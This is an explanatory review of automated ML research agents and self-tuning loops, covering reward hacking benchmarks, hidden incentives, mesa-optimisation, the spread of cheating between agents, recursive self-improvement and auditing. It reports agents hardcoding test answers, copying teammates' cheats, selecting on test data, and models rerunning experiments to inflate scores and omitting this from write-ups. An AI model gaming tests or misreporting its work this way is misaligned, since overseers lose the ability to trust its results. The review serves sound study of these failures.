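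The researchers ran the agents under three kinds of outer loop. One explored a tree of candidates, one kept refining the latest version, and one kept the best version so far, as autoresearch does. Almost every combination of agent and loop passed nearly all the visible tests and did much worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three loops. The gap was largest for OpenAI's Codex when the loop kept the best version, and for a third agent, OpenCode, when it searched a tree. Longer searches didn't close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

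Zhao and colleagues' term for this whole gap, reward hacking, is too broad. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table, which is clearly a hack. But an agent that builds two features separately and can't make them work together may just have failed at a hard task. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that explanation too. The distinction doesn't affect the outer loop, because both programs get the same visible score.

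### Hidden incentives

In these experiments the data stays the same whatever the agent does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners whose outputs affect the data they receive later. Such a learner can improve its score by making future data easier. They call this incentive hidden if the training method doesn't lead the learner to act on it, and they found that adding an outer loop can make the learner act on it.

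Their clearest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice. The rewards are:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the learner's reward by ½ in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −½. The inner training gives no weight to future rewards, so it should teach the learner to defect. Defection is the desired result here because a learner that ignores the future has no reason to manipulate its own data. With ordinary policy-gradient training, the learners did defect.

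The researchers then added population-based training, which regularly replaces the weakest learners with copies of the strongest. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated. The outer loop compared rewards in the latest round, where a habitual cooperator usually gets 0 and a habitual defector −½. It therefore kept copying cooperators, even though inner training pushed every learner towards defecting. The outer loop was meant to tune only the learning rate, but it also copied the weights, so it could select a behaviour directly. A grid search that retrains every model from scratch has much less control over the weights.

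A second test gave the same result for prediction. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error, but if the first number has a variance of 1, it lowers the next round's squared error by 1. Gradient descent on the current error almost never produced this behavior, but population-based training often did.

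Krueger and colleagues identified two mechanisms. The first is a longer time horizon. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that added up rewards over a set number of rounds, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one. The second is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation is correlated with high rewards even when the outer loop counts only one round. This correlation can also sustain cooperation without an outer loop. Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it too gave no weight to the future. Removing the outer loop therefore doesn't guarantee that a hidden incentive stays hidden.

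The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates several learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates therefore leaves the benefit to the next learner and gains no advantage in the selection. This reduced cooperation nearly to its original level in most set-ups, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round.

In a simulated news service where recommendations changed what readers liked and how often they returned, population-based training produced more accurate predictions but also faster and larger changes in readers. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed readers more than ordinarily trained ones did at the same accuracy. Because the simulation guaranteed that recommendations would change readers, it shows only that an outer loop can amplify the effect, not how large the effect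 would be on a real service.

These systems are tiny, and the learner in the prisoner's dilemma has just one parameter. The newer benchmarks above don't test the same idea, because their agents can't influence the data. Most of the loops described so far can't either. Autoresearch, for instance, scores every candidate on the same stored text. The risk is greater for a loop that tunes a system in use and takes its validation data from that system's users.

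### What the trained model is aiming at

An outer loop can select behaviour that the inner objective doesn't specify. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses the related problem that a model can score well on an objective without having adopted it.

In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get identical scores in training. In a maze with a blue door and a red box, the first goes to the door and the second goes to the box. In the paper's terms, the base objective is the criterion used to train the model. If the trained model itself searches among possible actions or plans, its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses for that search.

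The argument is about ordinary training, but it also applies to an outer loop. If every validation maze has a red door, trying a thousand learning rates won't distinguish the two agents. Adding some blue doors would distinguish them, but more varied validation data helps only with differences that somebody thought to test. In the paper's most worrying case, a model behaves well during evaluation because this serves some other aim, and more tests of the same kind might not help at all.

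Varied tasks may also make training more likely to produce a model that searches. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy calculation of this, shown here with made-up numbers. Suppose training has 1,000 units of effort to prepare a model for N different situations. Without search, each situation gets 1,000/N units. If building in search takes 200 units and adds the equivalent of 5 units to every situation, each gets 800/N + 5. The model without search does better with ten situations (100 against 85), but the model with search does better with a thousand (5.8 against 1).

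There are good objections to this argument. Many trained models may have no objective and only apply a large set of learned rules. Nobody has a precise general definition of an "optimiser", which makes the claim hard to test. The paper offers theoretical arguments instead of experiments, and states that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

Later experiments support the weaker claim that training can teach a model to exploit loopholes its developers didn't intend. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that learned to exploit features of their training environment, such as hidden correlations, even though the reward function was correct. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models on identical tasks. V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement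 learning, did so in 13.9%, but this comparison covers only one pair of models. None of these results shows what a model is aiming at internally, since a learned habit of taking shortcuts would produce the same behavior.

### When reward hacking fell

AIDE², whose outer loop rewrites a research agent's harness, gives a more encouraging result. After the search, Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on a type of task the search had not used: speeding up kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics card.

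Each agent saw how fast its kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into the training code of a real model. They counted a hack if the kernel had run at least about 2% faster on its own, but either crashed during training or lost more than half of its speedup there. There were 38 combinations of kernel and training code:

| Agent | Reward hacking rate | Cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
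| AIDE₀ (starting agent) | 55% | 21 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 39% | 15 |
| AIDE₈₅ (final agent) | 32% | 12 |
| Weco's commercial agent | 39% | 15 |

If the cases were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 would be about two standard errors. The final agent's lead over the commercial one is only three cases, which could easily be chance. The measure also counts kernels that failed for reasons other than hacking, and an agent that never sped anything up would get the best possible score, 0%. Still, the result goes against the simple prediction that selecting agents by a score makes them hack more.

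The separation of public and private scores is a plausible explanation. An agent that exploits the public score tends to submit solutions that do badly on the private data, so the outer loop rejects the harness that produced them. In SpecBench, by contrast, the outer loops selected on the same visible tests that the agents were trying to pass. But private scores don't prevent agents from exploiting a flaw that both evaluations share. The researchers also didn't run a version of AIDE² that selected on public scores, which would have tested this explanation directly.

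They also couldn't identify which rewrites lowered the rate. AIDE₈₅ has several new safeguards, but some probably didn't contribute to the drop. One penalises suspiciously high scores, but it never changed which solution the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on the runs from the other test benchmarks. Another repairs the scoring script of a single task. A third reminds the language model that hidden data will decide its score, which may have helped, although a similar warning made little difference to most agents in BAITBENCH. The new search method and the shorter prompts could also have contributed.

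Before the agent fixed it, the script marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues find it notable that the agent fixed the script instead of exploiting it. But the bug was lowering the agent's score, so fixing it was also the way to get a higher one. The fix also shows that a rewrite of the agent could affect how its own work was scored.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

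A hack survives when the outer loop keeps the code that contains it. When several agents share their results, it can also spread by example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass a test and to report any problem they couldn't solve.

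Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier solutions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because some problems probably lead to more cheating than others, whatever the teammates do. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw, and the effect was still very large. Seeing one rather than none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. The 44% rate is probably so high because one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading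 that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't shown the sentence.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected cheats in the record also cheated. This matters for research agents that read a history of past attempts, because the history often includes failures. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came before a cheat had been accepted, but 82% of agents still cheated when the warnings came afterwards.

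The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each network. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is less controlled than the one with planted records, because only the planted agents' behaviour was fixed in advance, but the cheating rate did rise from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

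Cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Within a single conversation, though, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the rate without any exposure.

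Not every model copied its teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

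## Do the gains compound from one round to the next?

Gains compound only if the improved system is also better at making the next improvement, as when a workshop uses each new lathe to build a more accurate one. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, and each built on the one before. The gains did not compound, because Weco's commercial agent wrote every rewrite, rather than the improved system.

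Suppose a system starts with a score of 100 and every round of improvement costs the same:

| Round | Constant gains | Shrinking gains | Growing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 115 | 122 |
| 3 | 130 | 117.5 | 136.4 |
| 4 | 140 | 118.75 | 153.7 |

In the third column each gain is half the previous one, so the score never passes 120. In the last column each gain is 20% larger than the previous one. After two rounds the last column is only two points ahead of the column with constant gains, a difference that noise could easily hide.

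The direct test of compounding is to give the old improver and the new one the same starting system and budget, and see which improves it more. Comparing the gains from each round isn't enough, because later gains may be larger only because the developer spent more or switched to a newer language model. Gains can also shrink while the improver gets better. If it gets 20% better but the easy changes are gone and the remaining ones are worth half as much, a gain of 10 is followed by a gain of 6.

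### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran this comparison, which they call the ignition test, on AIDE₄₇, the incumbent from step 47 of the main run. In one arm AIDE₄₇ rewrote itself, and in the other Weco's commercial agent rewrote it. Each arm had three independent runs of 50 steps. One of the three task families that had shaped AIDE₄₇ was improving other agents' harnesses, which gave some reason to expect it to do well.

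The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the rewriter and 0.782 with the commercial agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the commercial agent. But with three runs for each agent, one or two lucky early rewrites could produce that difference, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They claim only that AIDE₄₇ is not obviously worse at rewriting.

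The final grades are also hard to interpret because the main run ended at almost the same level, 0.778. The two rewriters may be equally good, or these tasks may leave little room for improvement with this language model, in which case even a much better rewriter would have finished near 0.78.

A decisive test would need many more runs. Assuming final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, detecting a true difference of 0.01 between the rewriters four times out of five would take about 17 runs per arm. That difference is about what one accepted rewrite added in the main run. The 34 runs would take roughly four days each, and the system would have to grade 1,700 rewrites in total. Detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 64 runs per arm.

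Srikanth and colleagues would also want to test every final agent on the four external benchmarks, because the outer loop selects agents by its own grade. Their protocol for those benchmarks takes 223 runs per agent, or about 7,600 for 34 agents. At $20 a run, the budget in one of their other experiments, this would cost about $150,000 on top of the searches. Even a clear win would show compounding for only one generation. To show it for the next, the agent that AIDE₄₇ produced would have to beat AIDE₄₇ as a rewriter, and so on for each later generation.

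### Can agents invent a training method?

AIDE² changes only the code around a fixed language model. A loop that improved the models themselves would eventually need new training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents can invent one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-card time, no internet access, and the task of finding a new method that beat a strong existing baseline. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

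Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and part of the gain came from rerunning the same experiment. At equal training time and without the reruns, it achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have copied methods it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the figures. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The overstatement matters for compounding as much as the low scores do, because an outer loop that relied on these write-ups would have adopted a useless method and started the next round from it.

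Newer models did better, but the answer was probably already in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never named the method in its account, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result when the researchers gave it the paper. So the models had difficulty implementing the method, not just coming up with it.

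The test measures results against SDPO, a method that worked well enough to publish, and many human researchers with 3,000 hours of computing would also fail to find something as good. Comparison with a different method might also have given quite different percentages. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* supports the same conclusion. In that study, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The agents' recurring faults included poor judgement of what is worth publishing and a failure to abandon unproductive approaches.

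### What the laboratories count

The companies' own figures are more favourable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's agents perform on its real research work. In October 2026, the agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

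This success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and those choices can change. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 35%. If they learn to delegate four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 50% with no change in the agents. The rate can also understate improvement, because researchers may delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents more. It also leaves out the time people spend finding out which results are wrong.

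In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models provided the ratings for this estimate, so it would be inflated if they credited Claude too generously. Claude's share can also grow without replacing any human work. If people do 100 units of research and Claude adds 35 units of experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run, Claude's share is 26%, but people are as busy as before. In that case, how much faster the research goes depends on how useful the extra experiments are.

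Estimates of how much work AI does depend heavily on the measure. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Read as a share of research, that figure is far higher than Anthropic's own estimate three months later. These measures describe how much work AI does, but they don't directly test compounding, which depends on whether that work makes the next model arrive sooner.

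### The case that compounding is near

The best evidence on that point comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, that growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of it. By simple subtraction, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

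A small randomised experiment supports the mechanism. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment resembles the ignition test with people in the loop, since both groups started from the same script and only the improver differed. But the task had a clear score and needed no new research idea, and speeding up a script is very different from training a better model.

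Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), makes the full argument that gains compound. He argues that AI companies have internal models stronger than any the public can use, and that the acceleration is clear only when those models are included. He also cites an extrapolation of Anthropic's figures in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If each model does speed up work on the next, it would be a mistake to wait for progress to slow.

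Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, that includes the analysis of bottlenecks, on which the forecast largely depends. Salvaggio points to the timing, about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. On the evidence METR could publish, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. A single useful tool could also double the pace. If the gains compound, the pace should keep rising with later models, and one measured jump can't establish that.

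### The case for limits

Whether gains speed up or peter out depends on a race between better researchers and harder problems. Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's capability takes 12 months, and every doubling makes research twice as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months. If it takes three times as much, it needs 18 months, even though the researchers are twice as fast. The last column below shows what happens if 3 of the 12 months are training time that nobody can shorten:

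| Doubling | 1.5 times the research | 3 times the research | 1.5 times, plus 3 fixed months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9 | 18 | 9.8 |
| 3rd | 6.8 | 27 | 8.1 |
| 4th | 5.1 | 40.5 | 6.8 |

In the middle column, the gains compound in the sense defined above, because each system is better at making improvements than its predecessor, but progress still slows down. Srikanth and colleagues cite economic research that found ideas in many fields become harder to find. In the last column, progress accelerates, but no doubling can take less than three months.

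Experiments on large models are slow and expensive however quickly an agent thinks of them. OpenRSI, a group building a benchmark from real model-development projects, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 hours per run on an H100, a high-end graphics card. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $12,000 to $42,000. A loop that needs hundreds of such runs is limited by how many cards it has. Better algorithms might shorten the three fixed months by making experiments cheaper, but only as far as small experiments predict the results of large ones. The short-horizon bias in learning-rate tuning is one case where they don't.

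The sceptics also have data on the work itself. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with forecasts extrapolated from METR's benchmark, which measures how long a task, in human working time, an agent can complete. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task length is 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Benchmark tasks are tidy and a program can usually score them, which is often not true of real research tasks. Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October. Progress has continued, however, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) also argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden take-off.

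The doubling table depends almost entirely on how much harder each step gets, which nobody has reliably estimated. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Researchers could adapt METR's pilot by giving successive generations of models the same starting point and computing budget, but setting them a problem like Epoch's, where success requires a new method and someone other than the agent measures the gain.

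## What can an auditor check in a self-tuned pipeline?

An auditor who has only the final model can measure how well it performs on new data. If the developer reported a higher figure, the auditor usually needs more access to find out why.

Suppose a developer reports 92.4% accuracy on 1,000 validation examples, and an auditor measures 90% on 10,000 fresh ones. The search may have picked the luckiest of many candidates, validation examples may have leaked into training, or the scoring code may be wrong. Each kind of access helps with a different question:

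| Access | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Final model | How accurate it is on fresh data |
| Final settings and training data | Whether retraining from scratch, with several seeds, gives a similar model |
| Training and scoring code | Whether validation data can reach training, and whether the score is computed correctly |
| Full record of trials | How many candidates the search compared, and how much of the gain luck could explain |
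| Ability to rerun the search | Whether the claimed process leads to this model, and how much the outcome varies |

The best of 100 equally good candidates scores about 2.4 points too high on average, so if the record lists that many, luck explains the whole gap. If it lists only one, luck would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, and the auditor should look for a leak or missing trials. Retraining is worthwhile even when the model tests well, because a warm-started model's accuracy can come from earlier settings.

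### Trials that nobody reports

Leaving out trials can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier with two optimisers, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. When they tuned only the learning rate, SGD was more accurate, as an earlier study had found. When they also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's formula that people usually leave at its default, the two were about equally accurate.

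A follow-up search used values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². Adam divides each step by a measure of recent gradient size plus ε. When ε is this large, the gradient size hardly affects the divisor, and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum. The tie is unsurprising, but someone who saw only the first search would have concluded that Adam was worse. Significance tests don't help, because they measure variation within one search, not the effect of choosing a different one. Cooper and colleagues therefore want a log to include the ranges and grid spacing as well as the code, random seeds, measurements and total running time.

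They also ask what an auditor could safely conclude if a demon had prepared the logs. The demon can run searches with any permitted ranges and seeds and erase any logs, but it has a limited computing budget. A conclusion is safe if the demon couldn't have produced convincing logs for both that conclusion and its opposite. An honest developer who tries several ranges and reports the one that worked is doing a mild version of what the demon does.

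Random search can provide this protection. The auditor splits the trials into R groups of K and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is enough if

R ≥ √(t·e^(γK)/K),

where t is the demon's budget, counted here in trials. The constant γ limits how much the permitted searches can differ: no setting may be more than e^γ times as likely in one as in another. With K = 10 and γ = 0.1, a demon with 1,000 trials requires 17 groups, or 170 honest trials. A demon with 100,000 trials requires 1,650, so honest developers need far less computing than the demon has.

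This advantage depends on people agreeing closely on the ranges beforehand. If γ is 0.5, the first figure rises from 170 trials to 1,220, which is more than the demon's budget. The theorem doesn't cover the switch from a fixed ε to a tuned one, because tuning ε can reach settings outside the fixed-ε search.

In practice, Cooper and colleagues used a looser rule. They repeatedly drew small samples from 200 trials per optimiser, and SGD outperformed Adam in 21% of the draws. Because SGD did not outperform Adam in the other 79%, an auditor who requires 75% agreement would conclude that SGD is not better, while one who requires 80% would draw no conclusion.

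The size of the search can also reverse a comparison. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compared two programs that rate the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network when each had fewer than about ten random trials, but the neural network did better with more. In another comparison, a published finding about how to use a pretrained language model held only for tuning budgets between about six hours and one day.

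"Show Your Work" recommends reporting the expected best validation score for every budget up to the one used. This requires no further training because the score can be calculated from the existing trials. Suppose five random trials score 36%, 37%, 38%, 39% and 40%. The expected score is 38% for a single trial and 38.8% for the best of two, if the two are drawn at random from the five scores and the same score can be drawn twice.

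*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. In the example, the bias arises because the same trial can come up twice. Averaging over all pairs of different trials gives 39%.

These curves can also show that a published score must have taken a lot of tuning. Dodge and colleagues estimated that one result had required about 18 days of GPU time, which the original paper hadn't mentioned. They also checked 50 random papers from a 2018 language-processing conference against their own checklist, and none reported everything on it.

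The calculation requires independent trials, so it suits random search but not a research agent that learns from earlier scores. The agent's first ten trials are one example of a ten-trial search, and shuffling its log doesn't produce more examples. An auditor needs several complete searches to draw the same curve for an agent.

### What logs reveal that a paper doesn't

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine learning experiments and write papers about them. The researchers invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the language models couldn't have seen it in training.

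In one test, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory each had to choose one of five finished experiments. When the test scores were swapped so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49% of the time, up from 0% before the swap. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were therefore using test data to decide what to report, which makes the reported score too high. A reader who sees only the chosen experiment can't detect this.

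In another test, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so no method should have scored much above 80% or 70% on the full test set. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In these runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with made-up data, rather than training on the test data, and its papers didn't always mention the replacement. An auditor who can rerun a system could use the same test, because a score above the ceiling is a clear sign that something is wrong.

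Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four kinds of flaw. For each kind it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code:

| Flaw | Caught, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
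| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, and it improved most on data leakage.

A 30% false-alarm rate is still a serious problem when flaws are rare. If 100 of 1,000 projects have a flaw, the auditor catches 78 of them but also flags 270 sound projects, so only 22% of its warnings are correct. That is accurate enough to choose which projects a person should examine, but not to reject papers automatically. A newer model might do better.

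The experiment also assumed that the logs were accurate. Leakage and misused metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers inserted them by hand and edited the logs to match. The detection rates don't apply to a system whose logs leave out what it did.

### Checking a training run by repeating it

An auditor can test a log by repeating some of the training it records. During training, the developer saves the model's state at regular intervals and publishes a hash of each saved state, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the state changes. The auditor loads one saved state, repeats the training steps that followed and compares the result with the next saved state. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021.

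If a run has 1,000 intervals, checking 50 takes about 5% of the original computing. But 50 random checks have only a 5% chance of finding a single forged interval, and a forger may need only one to swap in a different model between two saved states. Jia and colleagues' scheme therefore checks the intervals with the largest changes in the weights. That would expose a sudden swap, but a few batches of poisoned data may not cause an unusually large change. Repeating every interval would find both. It takes as much computing as the original training, although the intervals can run in parallel. The developer also has to keep all the saved states, which can take many terabytes for a large model.

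Repeating the steps on different hardware often gives slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Different graphics cards can add the same long list of numbers in different orders, and the resulting differences can grow over thousands of steps. REPLAY also requires exact repeats, but it can use the same machine throughout.

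An auditor using different hardware has to accept near matches, which makes forgery somewhat easier. In 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues described ways to pass proof-of-learning checks with little computation and without doing the claimed training. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh obtained exact matches across three types of Nvidia card, for ResNet-50 and a small version of the language model GPT-2. Their method computes at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the results, and records which way to round in close cases.

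With a cryptographic proof, an auditor can check the training without repeating it. The developer's computer produces a short file showing that every training step followed the stated rule, starting from data and weights the developer had fixed in advance. Other people can check the file without seeing the data or the weights. In Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, checking took 130 milliseconds. But producing the proof took 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, trained on 16 images per step. A graphics card completes such a step in a small fraction of a second. At Kaizen's speed, proving one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 33 days, and proving one pass for each of 100 trials would take nearly nine years on one machine.

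A proof that covers only the winning run doesn't show how many other runs the developer discarded. An auditor could replay all 700 five-minute experiments in Karpathy's test in up to 58 hours, or a random 35 in about three. Either check can confirm that the listed trials took place, but not that the list is complete, because the developer may have run others elsewhere and deleted them. Testing the winner on fresh data is a better defence, because it can expose a result that was selected by luck even if the auditor doesn't know the number of trials.

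If a language model chose the experiments, an auditor can rerun each saved script but may not be able to repeat the choices. For example, The AI Scientist v2 originally used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write its code. Anthropic deprecated that model in August 2025, so Luo and colleagues had to use OpenAI's o3-mini instead, which meant they studied a slightly different system from the one its developers had described.

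Full reruns can still reveal things that a single log can't. Luo and colleagues had Agent Laboratory choose four benchmarks from a list of 20 and shuffled the list each time. In 82% of the runs that made a choice, it took the first four on the list. A log from one run would show which four benchmarks it chose, but not that their position had mattered. When exact repetition is impossible, an auditor can check whether a fresh agent reaches a similar score from a very short summary, as in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

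### Code that people can read but not explain

An auditor who has all the code and logs may still not know why a tuned pipeline works. AIDE₈₅, the final agent from the AIDE² search, is a good example because its source code is readable and Srikanth and colleagues have described its main parts.

The starting agent, AIDE₀, always builds on its highest-scoring solution. AIDE₈₅ instead gives each solution one of five strategy labels, such as "conservative" or "ensemble", and treats the choice of strategy as a bandit problem. On 70% of steps it uses UCB1, a standard formula that adds a bonus to each strategy's average score, with larger bonuses for strategies it has tried less. The usual bonus is √(2 ln N/n), where N is the total number of tries and n is the number for that strategy. After 20 tries, a strategy that averaged 0.70 over 12 of them gets 0.70 + 0.71 = 1.41. One that averaged 0.60 over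 three gets 0.60 + 1.41 = 2.01, so the agent tries it next. On the other 30% of steps, the agent picks a strategy at random, favouring those whose best solutions scored highest. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy.

AIDE₈₅ also has a failure memory. When at least 15% of a run's solutions have bugs, the agent adds up to three recurring error messages to its prompts. AIDE² set the 15% threshold itself, and an auditor can't tell from the code whether 10% or 25% would have worked just as well.

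The penalty on suspiciously high scores has no effect on which candidate the agent chooses, and it never changed the choice in replayed runs. It lowers each top candidate's score based on how far that score is from the top candidates' median. Suppose three candidates score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the penalty is half the distance from the median. The adjusted scores are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.65, so the same candidate wins. The actual rule also keeps the candidates in the same order. Someone who read only the comments or variable names could easily have listed the penalty as a working safeguard.

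The patch to the broken scoring script raises a different problem. The agent described it as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode", which seems accurate. But a solution that fails one case may now get credit for the rest, so scores on this task from before and after the patch are no longer comparable. An auditor would want to rescore the older agents' solutions with the repaired script before attributing any gain on the task to better research.

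Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components improve performance and which, if any, are unused leftovers. The bandit search is the most elaborate change, but the gains could come mainly from shorter prompts. On two of the four external benchmarks, AIDE₀'s prompts were about 50 times as long as AIDE₈₅'s by the end of a run. When a run has a fixed dollar budget, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

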